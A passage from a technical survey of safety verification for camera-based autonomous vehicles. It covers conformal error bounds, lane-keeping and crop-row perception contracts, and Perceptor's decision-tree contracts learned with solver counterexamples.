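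A single smooth function needs less data because samples from neighbouring states help to fit it at each state. It gives the right answer if its form suits the errors, as 0.18 + 0.9 × |d| does in the example, but a straight line could not follow the jump at 0.92. A random sample hardly ever contains the same state twice, so no method can measure conformance separately at every state, and any claim about one state relies on samples from its neighbours.

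### Ball or box, quantile or largest error

A ball has one radius for all outputs, so the outputs need a common unit. The landing system's perception returns three positions in metres and two angles in radians. A ball with a radius of 4 would allow an error of 4 metres in the distance to the runway, but also a heading error of 4 radians, which is more than half a turn. Dividing each output by its typical error solves this, and so does using a box with its own half-width for each output.

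A box contains an estimate only if all outputs are within their limits at once. If each of five outputs stays within its limits 90 per cent of the time, the whole estimate may be inside the box only half the time. Fitting each output at 98 per cent is enough for a joint share of 90 per cent. Neither a ball nor an upright box can express that two errors occur together, for instance that the camera reads the heading too far left whenever it reads the position too far right. A tilted ellipsoid can, and this helps with the proof if such errors cancel in the steering.

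Using the largest observed error covers every sample, but a single mislabelled image can then determine the contract's width. The largest error also tends to grow with the sample size, whereas a quantile stabilises. The maximum still gives a statistical guarantee. If N calibration errors and one new error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or 1 per cent with 99 calibration errors.

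This is the simplest case of conformal prediction. In general, the bound is the calibration error with rank (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and a new error exceeds it with probability at most α. Conformal prediction needs fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so an unlucky set can give a bound that new errors exceed with probability greater than α.

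### Bounds for whole runs and regions chosen for the proof

The per-image conformance rate is a poor guide to conformance over a whole drive. If each estimate conformed with probability 0.9 independently of the others, fewer than one in ten thousand 90-step runs would conform throughout. Errors in successive images tend to be correlated, so the true rate is probably higher, but LearnContract does not estimate it.

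Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into M boxes. For each box, they take the largest error that occurred in each recorded run while the vehicle was in that box. They then apply conformal prediction to these errors, one per run, to get a bound for the box with a failure probability of at most α/M. The probability that a new run breaks any of the M bounds is therefore at most α. The bounds correspond to a contract whose sets are balls around the true value, with one radius per box.

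They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to swing up one hill to get over the other. A neural network estimates the car's position from a grey image of 400 by 600 pixels, and the controller receives the true velocity. The network had not been trained on blurred images, and when the researchers blurred its input, its errors varied greatly with the car's position. They recorded 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They used 500 of the rest to choose the boxes, which here are intervals of position, and the other 1,500 to compute the bounds. With α = 5 per cent and seven boxes, the bound for a box that every run crosses is the tenth largest of 1,500 numbers.

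The method sets the borders between the boxes with the later proof in mind, using a search algorithm modelled on natural selection to minimise a weighted sum of the bounds. The sum gives more weight to regions the car visits often and to early steps, because over-estimates of the reachable set accumulate. The researchers then computed the reachable positions over 90 steps on a track 1.8 units long.

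| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One radius everywhere | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| Seven equal boxes | 0.203 | 162 minutes |
| Seven boxes with chosen borders | 0.115 | 87 minutes |
| One radius per time step | 0.225 | 17 minutes |

With a single radius, the proof only locates the car to within about half the track. Seven boxes shrink that uncertainty to an eighth, and a good part of the gain comes from the choice of borders. But going from four equal boxes to five widened the reachable set from 0.230 to 0.520, presumably because the new borders cut the track in worse places. Computing time rises with more boxes because the software must follow both sides separately when a reachable set straddles a border.

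The last row shows the competing method, which lets the radius vary with time instead of position. In December 2025, Turnquist and the same group compared the methods again and gave the time-based method more runs for tuning. Its widest reachable set narrowed to 0.177, so the boxes' advantage shrank from about a half to about a third.

They also extended the method to boxes in several dimensions and let the failure probability differ between boxes. A one-tenth-scale racing car drove round a corner using laser distance measurements, and its perception errors were largest near the corner. Nine boxes in the plane gave a total reachable area of 2.456 square metres, against 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. The proven distance from the wall rose from 20 to 21 centimetres. All runs used the same throttle and started in a small area, so the car probably reached the corner at about the same step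 each time, and time gave nearly the same information as position. Letting the failure probability vary made little difference in either test.

Dividing the plane this way produces boxes that no recorded run has entered. The researchers merge each of these with the neighbour that has the smallest bound. The guarantee still holds for new runs like the recorded ones, since they hardly ever enter those boxes. But a vehicle that does enter one gets the most optimistic radius among the neighbouring boxes, with no data to support it. Boxes with some data but not enough cause a different problem, because with seven boxes and α = 5 per cent, conformal prediction returns an infinite bound unless it has at least 139 runs.

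The 95 per cent figure also depends on the controller that produced the recorded runs, because another controller would take the vehicle through the boxes along different paths. Waite and colleagues leave data from a different controller to future work.

### Later fitting methods

A later paper, *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), drops the dependence on the state. It treats the complete error history of a run as one sample and computes a single radius that holds at all sampling times with the chosen probability. The paper notes that this guarantee is an average over runs and does not hold for a particular state or trajectory. A run from a bad starting state may therefore be much less likely to stay within the radius.

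*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) splits the calibration data in two, as Waite and colleagues do, but fits a smooth function where they use boxes. It applies the method to the errors of a learned model that predicts the next state, though the method would suit perception errors equally well. On the first half of the data, a network learns the covariance of the error as a function of state and control input, which describes how large the error is in each direction and which components vary together. Conformal prediction then uses the second half to scale the sets this covariance defines. If the network learns the covariance badly, the scaling still corrects the overall share of errors the sets contain, so they are looser but still valid.

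This holds only if the calibration errors resemble new ones. The experiments calibrate on the same expert runs used to train the prediction model. A model usually does better on its training data than on fresh data, so the bounds may be too small, although the paper justifies the reuse on the grounds that these runs resemble those met during planning. The accepted failure probability was 10 per cent on two of the three tasks and 40 per cent on the third, in which a robot moves a rope.

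LearnContract takes the perception module as given and fits sets around its outputs. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also chooses what the module should output. It learns a projection from the image features of DINO, a large pretrained vision network, to a short list of numbers that a simple function of the state can predict. A box whose size and shape vary with the state bounds the remaining error. The controller is designed using this error model, so it can route the vehicle through states where the images are more informative. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated car and quadrotor, with images of at least 512 by 512 pixels, and on a small wheeled robot. The guarantee depends on an error bound calibrated on data.

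## Lane keeping with sets sized by the safety requirement

LearnContract takes both the centre and the radius of each set from data, so an engineer learns the conformance first and finds out later whether the safety proof succeeds. In their 2022 study, Hsieh and colleagues used data only for the centre. They then gave each set the largest radius that the safety requirement allows, and measured afterwards how many of the real module's outputs fell inside. Their method has four steps:

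1. Divide the states into cells.
2. Run the perception module on labelled images from each cell, and fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the ground truth to the perceived value by regression.
3. Find the perceived value closest to the fitted centre that makes the vehicle break the invariant from some state in the cell.
4. Subtract the solver's error bound from that distance and use the result as the cell's radius.

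### The nearest harmful estimate

In the one-number car, the tolerable estimates at offset d run from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. If regression puts the centre at the true offset, the nearest harmful estimate is 2 − d metres below it. In the cell from 0.8 to 1 metre, this distance is shortest at the lane edge, where d = 1, so the radius for the whole cell is just under 1 metre. The set at the lane edge runs from just above 0 to just under 2 metres. Estimates of up to 4 metres would be tolerable there, but a ball has the same radius on both sides, so the nearer limit sets the radius.

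If the camera reads 1.2 metres too far to the right, the fitted centre is d − 1.2. At d = 0.9, the centre is −0.3, which is below the lowest tolerable estimate of −0.2. The camera's typical estimate therefore takes the car out of the lane, so no ball around it is safe and the set for this cell is empty.

In general, the third step solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖y − (A × t + b)‖ over all states x in the cell and all perceived values y, subject to: the next state f(x, g(y)) breaks the invariant.

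Here t is the ground truth at x, and A and b come from the regression. Each if-branch of the controller becomes a constraint that links y to the steering command. The problem is non-linear, so Gurobi, the solver that Hsieh and colleagues used, may stop before it reaches the exact minimum. It returns the shortest distance it has found and a bound on how much this distance may exceed the true minimum. If it returns 1.00 with a bound of 0.02, the radius is 0.98, and the ball is certain to contain no harmful estimate.

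Sometimes the problem has no solution because no estimate can break the invariant from any state in the cell. The radius is then infinite, and the contract allows every output, so even a broken camera conforms to it in that cell. If the one-number car could move at most 0.3 metres sideways per step, this would happen in every cell within 0.7 metres of the centre line.

### Checking the controller's code

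The optimisation uses formulas for the controller and the dynamics, but a vehicle runs code, so Hsieh and colleagues repeated the proof with CBMC, which searches for inputs that make a C program violate a stated condition. They wrote the contract as a C function that returns an arbitrary value within the radius of the cell's centre. The controller code turns this value into a steering angle, and a third function computes the next state. CBMC checks the invariant for every state on the grid and every value the contract allows.

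This can uncover differences between a formula and its implementation. For example, the steering formula divides by the speed, while the code uses the library function atan2, which also works at zero speed. All the contracts passed. CBMC could not have found a mistake in the vehicle model, because the C version contains the same three lines of geometry.

### The lane-keeping experiment

The vehicle was a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, in the Gazebo simulator. It drives at 2.8 metres per second, its axles are 1.75 metres apart, and the controller acts ten times a second. Let d be the distance from the centre line and ψ the heading, both positive to the left, and let δ be the steering angle. With these numbers, the model becomes

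d' = d + 0.28 × sin(ψ + δ)
ψ' = ψ + 0.16 × sin δ

and the steering formula, known as the Stanley controller, is

δ = −(estimated ψ + arctan(0.161 × estimated d)), up to 35 degrees either way.

The safety requirement was the strict one, that V (the square root of d² + ψ²) must never increase. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023), the lead author's doctoral thesis, explains why this is enough. If V never increases, every set of states with V below some constant is an invariant, so there is no need to choose one in advance. The optimisation then uses the condition "increases V" in place of "breaks the invariant".

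The grid covered distances of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees on either side. It always had eight columns for distance, and only the heading divisions became finer.

| Grid | Size of a cell | Computing time, three road types | Computing time, two-lane road only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.3 m by 6° | 271 s | 364 s |
| 8 × 10 | 0.3 m by 3° | 617 s | 765 s |
| 8 × 20 | 0.3 m by 1.5° | 1,097 s | 1,351 s |

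Each cell took between 7 and 10 seconds, so the total time grew in proportion to the number of cells. The images came from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. States and conditions were sampled uniformly, with at least 300 images per cell, or at least 48,000 for the finest grid.

With 300 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.2 percentage points at 90 per cent confidence, so a cell needs a measured conformance of 96.2 per cent to support a claim of 90 per cent. For all 160 cells of the finest grid together, the margin grows to 11.1 points, so the same claim would need a measured conformance above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

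The proof also has a gap, because the car can leave the grid and the contract has no sets outside it. Suppose a car is 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points 15 degrees to the right, back towards the lane. If the fitted centre is unbiased, the radius in its cell is a little under 0.2. An estimate inside that radius can turn the car to almost 16 degrees, which is outside the grid, while V falls. A complete proof needs either cells for larger headings or an additional requirement that the car stay on the grid.

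### Reading the conformance maps

Hsieh and colleagues drew each result as a map of distance against heading, colouring each cell by the share of test estimates that fell inside its set. On the finest grid, the share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells, but every map had a patch of empty cells around the point where the car is centred and aligned with the lane.

The patch has two causes. First, the strict requirement leaves no tolerance at the centre point, as in the one-number car. Since the worst state in a cell determines the radius, every cell that touches this point has a radius of zero, however fine the grid is. Second, in other nearby cells, even a small bias makes the fitted centre itself harmful, so the set is empty. Dividing the headings more finely cannot shrink the patch below 0.3 metres on either side, because the columns stay the same width. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using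 smaller cells near the centre.

They also tried other error functions, and the location of the empty region depended on the function. When V was the distance alone, the empty cells formed a band along the centre line. A third choice was the combined error |ψ + arctan(0.161 × d)|, which is zero whenever the correct steering angle is zero. This happens along a line of states in which the car is off centre but already points back at the right angle, and the maps had a diagonal band of empty cells there. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the study, used this combined error for its main result.

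Two opposite corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre line and points away from it, were also empty. Hsieh and colleagues call these states truly unsafe, but the controller handles them well when its estimates are correct. For example, a car 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing 15 degrees to the left steers 26 degrees to the right. One step later, it is 1.15 metres from the line, its heading is 11 degrees, and V has fallen from 1.23 to 1.16. The nearest harmful estimate was about 0.21 away from the true values. The empty corners must therefore come from LaneNet, whose estimates there either scatter widely or are so biased that the fitted centre is close to a harmful value.

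The shape of the sets may also contribute, because the ball measures metres and radians on one scale. At the corner state, the controller tolerates a heading error of 12 degrees, or a distance error of 1.4 metres if the heading is right, but the ball excludes every estimate with a distance error above about 0.2 metres. An empty cell is therefore a warning but does not prove that the camera endangers the car there. The method also works with other norms and with rescaled outputs.

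Conformance improved as the cells became smaller. A straight line fits the module's response better over a small range of headings, and a smaller cell may leave out the state that forced the radius down. It also improved when the test images came only from two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates then varied less and more of them fell within the radius. (The separate computing times suggest that the researchers fitted the centres again for these maps, which would help too.)

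A grid needs many more images when perception returns more than two numbers. With eight slices for each of five outputs, it has 32,768 cells and needs almost 10 million images at 300 per cell. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also divided the states by level sets of the error function V, which here are rings of states where V lies between two values. They used eight rings and cut them into four quadrants, which makes 32 cells. The number of rings doesn't depend on the number of outputs, but the number of quadrants doubles with each additional output, so five outputs would give 256 cells and need about 77,000 images. They built the rings from three different norms, and the maps had the same empty regions around the centre and in the corners.

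### Replacing the strict requirement with a barrier

In a further test, Hsieh and colleagues required only that V stay at or below 1.27. Such a limit, called a barrier, must include every starting state, where V is at most 1.23, and exclude every state outside the lane, where V is more than 2, so any number in between would work. The empty cells around the centre disappeared, but those in the corners remained.

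This improvement is weak evidence about LaneNet. In one step, the car moves at most 0.28 metres sideways and turns at most 5.3 degrees, so V can rise by at most 0.295. From any state where V is below 0.975, no estimate can take the car across the barrier in a single step. This holds for all cells within 0.9 metres of the centre line, which make up three quarters of the grid. The radius in these cells is therefore infinite, and even random estimates score 100 per cent there.

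The proof then depends entirely on the outermost column on each side, where the empty corners are. With an unbiased centre, the radius at the corner state would now be about 0.35, well above the 0.21 under the strict requirement, but LaneNet still does not meet it. The thesis poses the barrier problem for the whole set of states at once, which would give a single radius for the entire lane, determined by the states next to the barrier.

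The border of the grid also matters more with a barrier. The middle cells allow any estimate, so the car may turn another 5 degrees at every step. The set with V up to 1.27 includes headings of up to 73 degrees, but the grid only covers headings up to 15 degrees.

### Fifty drives with the contract in place of the camera

To test whether the contract behaves like LaneNet in motion, the researchers ran the simulated car with the contract that had the lowest conformance, which came from the coarsest grid. At every step, the program picked a random value from the contract's current set and passed it to the controller. The car made 50 runs of 3 seconds each, starting between 0.6 and 0.9 metres from the centre line with a heading of at most 3 degrees. The researchers repeated the runs from the same starting points with LaneNet and with the true values.

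The average tracking error V was almost the same with the contract as with LaneNet, and both differed from the error in drives with true values. This is good evidence that the fitted centres reproduce LaneNet's bias, but weaker evidence that the sets contain LaneNet's outputs, because the comparison uses means and standard deviations, and a single estimate outside the set can break the proof. The starting points also avoid the corners, and 3 seconds cover only 8.4 metres of road.

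### Following crop rows

The second study used CropFollow, a navigation system for a small robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of plants. The same four steps worked with a different vehicle, network and error function.

| | Lane keeping | Crop-row following |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LaneNet | ResNet-18 |
| Controller output | Steering angle, up to 35° | Turning rate, up to 29° per second |
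| Speed and time step | 2.8 m/s, 0.1 s | 1 m/s, 0.05 s |
| Unsafe | More than 2 m from the centre line | More than 0.38 m from the middle of the row, or heading beyond 30° |
| Area of the grid | ±1.2 m, ±15° | ±0.228 m, ±30° |
| Cells | 40, 80 or 160 | 25, 100 or 400 |
| Conditions | Three road types, day and dawn | Three growth stages of corn, two of tobacco |

The heading limit is 30 degrees because the network's output becomes highly inaccurate beyond that. The distance limit of 0.38 metres is generous. The rows are 0.76 metres apart, so at that distance the middle of the robot is on the row and its side has already touched the plants. The 2021 version used a stricter distance limit of 0.228 metres.

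The maps resembled the car's. A diagonal band of cells was empty, as expected from the combined error function, which here is |ψ + arctan(0.1 × d)|. Two corners were also empty, and finer grids raised the conformance. Hsieh and colleagues think these results confirm their interpretation of the lane-keeping maps.

But the combined error is a poor basis for a safety proof. It consists almost entirely of the heading, because being 0.228 metres off centre adds only 1.3 degrees to it. A robot that starts 0.228 metres to the left and points 30 degrees further left will pass the limit of 0.38 metres within eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, even if it receives perfect estimates and turns right as fast as it can. The combined error falls at every one of those steps. A contract can therefore meet its stated requirement, that this error never increases, and still let the robot run into the corn. In the lane,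 V = √(d² + ψ²) avoids this problem, because a car with a V below 2 is always less than 2 metres from the centre line.

### Where the doubt goes

The method guarantees that every non-empty set contains only tolerable estimates, so the remaining uncertainty about perception is how well it conforms to the sets. Many engineers would prefer this to LearnContract, where they have to decide what to leave out if the sets turn out too large for the proof. Here the safety requirement determines what to leave out, and the map shows the states in which the camera falls short.

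But a cell can have poor conformance because the requirement is too strict, the cell is too large, the ball has the wrong shape, or the camera is poor, and the conformance figure does not separate these causes. Running the same optimisation with the centre at the true value would separate some of them, and it needs no images. It gives the radius that a camera without bias would have. This radius is zero at the centre of the lane, so the requirement causes the poor conformance there, but it is comfortably large in the corners, which points to the camera.

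When a strong bias leaves a cell with an empty set, the contract also excludes any tolerable outputs that the module produces there. A set with a free shape could keep them, and later work used decision trees to build such sets for the same car.

Hsieh identifies the fixed invariant as a limitation and proposes searching for the invariant and the contract together. The thesis also reverses the order for a group of drones that hold a formation by comparing camera images. It first uses samples to bound the perception error at different relative positions, then uses a stability argument to bound how far from the formation the drones end up.

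The thesis also suggests using a finished contract as a test specification for the perception team, who could search for images that violate it without simulating the vehicle. For checks while driving, a second sensor such as GPS could replace the unknown ground truth, if the check allows for that sensor's errors.

Later work tries to reduce the doubt about conformance in two ways. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution, builds the perception abstraction from sampled runs, and separately validates the resulting guarantee in a deployment setting. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D’Souza and colleagues include the images in the proof. They compute "interval images", each representing all the pictures a camera could take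 from a region of a synthetic three-dimensional scene, and refine the regions when the result is too coarse. The proof needs no conformance measurement for that scene, but it would apply to a real road only if the road closely matched the scene.

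## Learning a contract as a decision tree with solver counterexamples

The balls that Hsieh and colleagues fitted for the lane-keeping car leave out many harmless estimates, because a single radius has to serve every direction. Astorga and colleagues worked with the same car and the same crop robot but let the sets take almost any shape. Their tool, Perceptor, runs the perception module on labelled images, which gives pairs of a ground truth and an estimate. It then searches for a logical formula about such pairs that meets two demands:

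- The formula allows every observed pair that preserves the invariant.
- It allows no pair, observed or not, that can break the invariant.

The first demand is a weak version of conformance, because it covers only the images at hand and Perceptor leaves out those with intolerable estimates. Finding a contract for a part of the lane therefore does not show that the camera is safe there. The second demand is one-step correctness.

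The largest safe set doesn't depend on any images, but it may have no formula. *2 Research Directions and 2 Ideas* (2022), a page of research notes that sketches the method, adds that the safe sets with simple formulas may not be comparable. In the one-number car, the tolerable pairs of d and p form a slanted strip, with p between 2d − 2 and 2d + 2. If a formula can describe only upright rectangles, a wide, low rectangle and a narrow, tall one can both be impossible to enlarge without leaving the strip, though neither contains the other. The observed pairs give a reason to prefer one of them.

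Astorga and colleagues don't expect people to write such formulas by hand, since it is hard to predict how a network will err in each part of the lane.

### The learner and the solver

*Learning Invariants using Decision Trees* (2015) had already treated the search for a program's invariant as a sorting task, in which a decision tree learns to separate good states from bad ones. Perceptor's tree sorts pairs. The camera's tolerable pairs are the positive examples, and the solver Gurobi supplies negative ones:

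1. The learner builds a decision tree that sorts every labelled pair correctly.
2. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree allows and that breaks the invariant.
3. If Gurobi finds one, Perceptor adds it as a negative example and returns to the first step.
4. If Gurobi finds none, the tree is the contract.

The learner is a modified version of C5.0, a standard program for building decision trees. At each node it picks the yes-or-no question that gives the most information about the labels. Such programs usually stop splitting when a leaf holds mostly one kind of example. Astorga and colleagues make theirs continue until every leaf holds only one kind, because one misplaced negative example would put a harmful pair into the contract.

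A finished tree can be translated into a formula, as *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (2017) describes for program invariants. The formula joins the answers along each path to a "true" leaf with "and", then joins the paths with "or", so a pair satisfies it if it reaches any such leaf.

The one-number car illustrates the loop in the region where d is between 0.5 and 1. Suppose that perceived offsets always lie between −3 and 3, and that the learner puts each threshold halfway between the nearest positive and negative examples. Three images gave the pairs (0.6, 0.5), (0.8, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.8), with the true offset first.

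| Round | The tree allows | Counterexample | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every estimate | d = 1, p = −3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | p of at least −1.25 | d = 1, p = −1.25 | 1.63 |
| 3 | p of at least −0.375 | d = 1, p = −0.375 | 1.19 |
| 4 | p of at least 0.0625 | none | |

The final threshold lies between the lowest estimate the camera gave, 0.5, and the lowest the controller tolerates at the lane edge, 0. The contract rejects p = 0 at an offset of 0.6, although that estimate would do no harm. It also allows p = 3, although no image produced an estimate close to that. A contract learned this way is safe and includes the data, but it doesn't measure how large the camera's errors are.

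### Features and the formula that the solver checks

The tree can test only the numbers it receives, called features. In the two-variable version, the features are the error in distance, the error in heading, their sum and their difference, each with either sign, which makes eight. The four-variable version starts from the true and estimated values of distance and heading, and forms sums and differences of all four.

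The two-variable version can fail because the same error may be harmless in one state and harmful in another. In the region above, an error of −1.2 takes the car from 0.5 to 0.85, but it takes the car from 1 to 1.1. If the camera produced the first pair and Gurobi found the second, no tree can separate them because their features are identical.

No feature in either version has the slope at which distance and heading errors cancel in the steering formula, so the tree has to approximate the edge of the tolerable set with a stepped boundary.

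The solver checks a statement about every configuration of the car:

if the contract allows the pair (t, y), and the configuration has ground truth t and satisfies the invariant, and the controller acts on y, then the invariant still holds afterwards.

Gurobi searches for a case in which all the conditions hold and the conclusion fails. For the car, such a case consists of a true position and heading, an estimate that the tree allows, a speed, and a next state where V exceeds both its previous value and the threshold ρ. The steering and the motion are non-linear, but the tree adds only linear inequalities. Perceptor keeps the true state and the estimate as a negative example and drops the speed.

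### A learned contract in words

One contract from the lane-keeping experiments applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees) to the right, back towards the line. Let D be how many metres further right the estimate puts the car than it really is, and H how many radians further right the estimate makes it point. With left positive, as before, the contract is:

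- if D + H is below 0.163, allow the estimate when H is below 0.132;
- otherwise, allow it when D + H is below 0.415 and (true distance + true heading + estimated heading) is at least 0.859.

The estimate may place the car a little too far right, as long as the heading error stays under 7.6 degrees. A combined error between 0.163 and 0.415 is acceptable only when the car is far from the line. If the heading estimate is exact, this distance must be at least 1.06 metres, or 1.18 metres if the car points inwards more steeply. The controller steers harder the further the estimate places the car from the line, so the same error does less damage at larger distances.

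The contract sets no limit in the other direction. It allows an estimate that puts the car 10 metres too far left, because the car then steers right as hard as it can, which from these states brings it closer to the centre line.

In the car's model, the contract is safe only under the relaxed invariant. Suppose the car is at 0.6 metres, points 0.16 radians inwards and receives an estimate with D = 0.03 and H = 0.13. At 2.8 metres per second, V rises from 0.6210 to 0.6223, which the strict invariant forbids but the relaxed one, with ρ = 1, permits. The margin is also thin at the outer edge. At 3 metres per second, the worst estimate that the contract allows at 1.2 metres and 0.10 radians lowers V only from 1.2042 to 1.2039.

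### Counterexamples that are not real

With margins this thin, small errors in the solver's arithmetic matter. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds its numbers, so it sometimes returns a pair that the tree already excludes, and the learner learns nothing from it. Perceptor therefore uses a second solver, Z3, to check whether the returned pairs are true counterexamples. The loop continues if at least one is. Otherwise, Perceptor accepts the contract.

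Astorga and colleagues concede that they have not proved such contracts safe. In these cases, Gurobi returned some false counterexamples and didn't establish that no real one exists. Z3 checks only the pairs that Gurobi returns, so it can't find a real counterexample that Gurobi missed because of a rounded sine. Mitra and colleagues describe contracts computed this way as always satisfying correctness, which is slightly too strong. Requiring V to stay below its limit by more than the solver's error would remove most of the doubt, though it would rule out some contracts whose margins are as small as the one above.

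### Which regions Perceptor solved

For the car, Astorga and colleagues drew 24,144 images uniformly over positions, headings, three road types and two kinds of light, or about 600 for each of the 40 regions. For the robot, they used 7,733 images in 25 regions. The table separates regions where every sampled estimate was tolerable from those where some were not. In the second group, the contract must include only the tolerable estimates. The averages cover only the regions where Perceptor found a contract.

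| Experiment | Variables | Solved, all estimates tolerable | Solved, some intolerable | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 14 | 494 s |
| Car, strict, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 30 | 1,007 s |
| Car, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 7 | 94 s |
| Car, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 9 | 98 s |
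| Car, relaxed, 2.5 to 3 m/s | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 14 | 344 s |
| Car, relaxed, 2.5 to 3 m/s | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 19 | 459 s |
| Robot, relaxed | 2 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 17 | 61 s |
| Robot, relaxed | 4 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 22 | 490 s |

For the car, Perceptor solved 209 of 240 cases, or 87 per cent. The hardest one took 141 rounds. Astorga and colleagues write that the four-variable version also solved all 30 cases in the first group at fixed speed, but their table lists 26.

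The relaxed results look better than they are, for the same reason as the barrier results of 2022. Within 0.6 metres of the centre line, V is at most 0.66, and it rises by less than 0.16 in one step, so no estimate there can push it past 1. The region of the printed contract measures 0.6 metres by about 3 degrees, which fits a grid of four columns and ten rows. With that grid, a contract that allows every estimate is correct for the 20 regions in the two middle columns, so the experiment tests LaneNet only in the two outer columns.

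For the robot, the researchers replaced the 2022 study's combined error, which could fall while the robot ran into the corn, with V = √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²). V is at most 1.02 in every starting state, and any such state is safe because the robot is within 0.37 metres of the middle of the row and points less than 30 degrees off. But with the speed, turning rate and ρ that Astorga and colleagues report, an estimate could break the invariant V ≤ 1.02 only from two small corners of the sampled states. That is inconsistent with the 11 regions that had intolerable estimates, so the experiment may have used a stricter setting.

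A contract also exists for many regions where the perception module is dangerous. Astorga and colleagues state that both systems are unsafe with their current networks. When the car is at the edge of the road and faces away from the lane, perception often fails and the controller drives the car off the road, and some of the training images already show this. Only the last car experiment has a contract for all 40 regions, and in 10 of them LaneNet had already violated the contract on the training data.

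### Tests on new images

A decision tree that must classify every example correctly can overfit the sample. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found that tools learning from solver counterexamples perform much worse as their formula language becomes richer. They attribute this partly to overfitting, not only to the larger number of candidates. Perceptor's results for the car are consistent with this, since the four-variable version always needed more rounds on average than the two-variable one.

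If a tree is too permissive, the solver finds a counterexample, so this kind of overfitting only makes learning take longer. The solver can't detect a tree that is too strict. If the learner draws a narrow region around 600 training pairs, the contract is provably safe but rejects harmless estimates outside that region, which only testing on new images can reveal.

Astorga and colleagues therefore simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds with LaneNet in the loop, and 400 runs of 10 seconds with the robot. Each drive supplied at least 400 pairs. They report "precision", the share of pairs that a contract sorts correctly by allowing the tolerable ones and excluding the others.

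| Experiment | Variables | Regions with all training estimates tolerable | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict | 2 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Car, strict | 4 | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| Car, relaxed | 2 | 99.9% | 79.6% |
| Car, relaxed | 4 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| Robot, relaxed | 2 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Robot, relaxed | 4 | 100% | 99.5% |

This precision figure differs from conformance. If a tenth of the estimates are intolerable and the contract excludes exactly those, its precision is 100 per cent and its conformance is 90. Apart from numerical errors, a proved contract can't admit an intolerable pair, so every mistake in the table is a harmless estimate that the contract rejects. In the worst case, the contract wrongly rejected nearly half of the new pairs. The two-variable version reached 90.7 per cent in the same experiment, which supports the worry about rich formulas. Under the relaxed invariant,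 however, the two-variable version did worse than the richer one.

The 99.9 per cent is less impressive than it appears because a car with a working controller spends most of a drive near the centre line, where the contract can allow everything. A second test avoids this problem by sampling positions and headings uniformly. It uses training images from one road and test images from three, and also compares the trees with the balls used in the 2022 method.

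| | Trees, 2 variables | Trees, 4 variables | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Tolerable training pairs included, first group | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Tolerable training pairs included, other regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Precision on new images, first group | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Precision on new images, other regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

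The trees are clearly better where the module errs badly. In the worst such region, the ball contained none of the tolerable pairs, while the worst tree sorted 72 per cent of the new images correctly. However, balls were designed for a different purpose, and the trees' averages cover only regions that have a tree. All the test images come from the same kind of simulation as the training images.

Padhi and colleagues recommend running several learners in parallel, each with a language of different richness. Running both versions of Perceptor this way would give at least 38 of the 40 regions a contract at fixed speed. If both versions found a contract for the same region, one could use new images to choose between them.

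Checking a pair against a contract takes about 0.003 seconds, so Astorga and colleagues propose using contracts as monitors on test tracks where other sensors supply the ground truth.

### Changing the controller instead of the formula

When Gurobi finds a harmful pair, Perceptor changes the formula and keeps the controller. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) changes the controller instead. In the one-number car, the shadow that made the camera return −1 at an offset of 0.8 took the car to 1.3. Perceptor would exclude this pair from the contract. Ghosh and colleagues would accept that the camera makes such errors and look for a controller that keeps the car safe despite them, such as one that steers back by a fifth of p, which takes the car only to 1.0.

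The method starts from a model in which perception makes no errors and finds controller settings that are safe under it. The search tool VerifAI then runs this controller in a simulator with the real perception module and looks for drives that fail. The method collects true states and their estimates from these drives, groups them into clusters, and fits a linear upper and lower limit to the estimates in each cluster. It then redesigns the controller for the wider error model and repeats the cycle until the search finds no failing drive.

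In the lane-keeping test, the steering was a weighted sum of the heading, which a compass and a map supplied accurately, and the camera's estimate of the distance. The first controller weighted heading by −0.5 and distance by −0.8. Data from only 11 failing drives changed these weights to −3.93 and −0.63, so the steering depended mostly on the heading. The search found no failures of the new controller.

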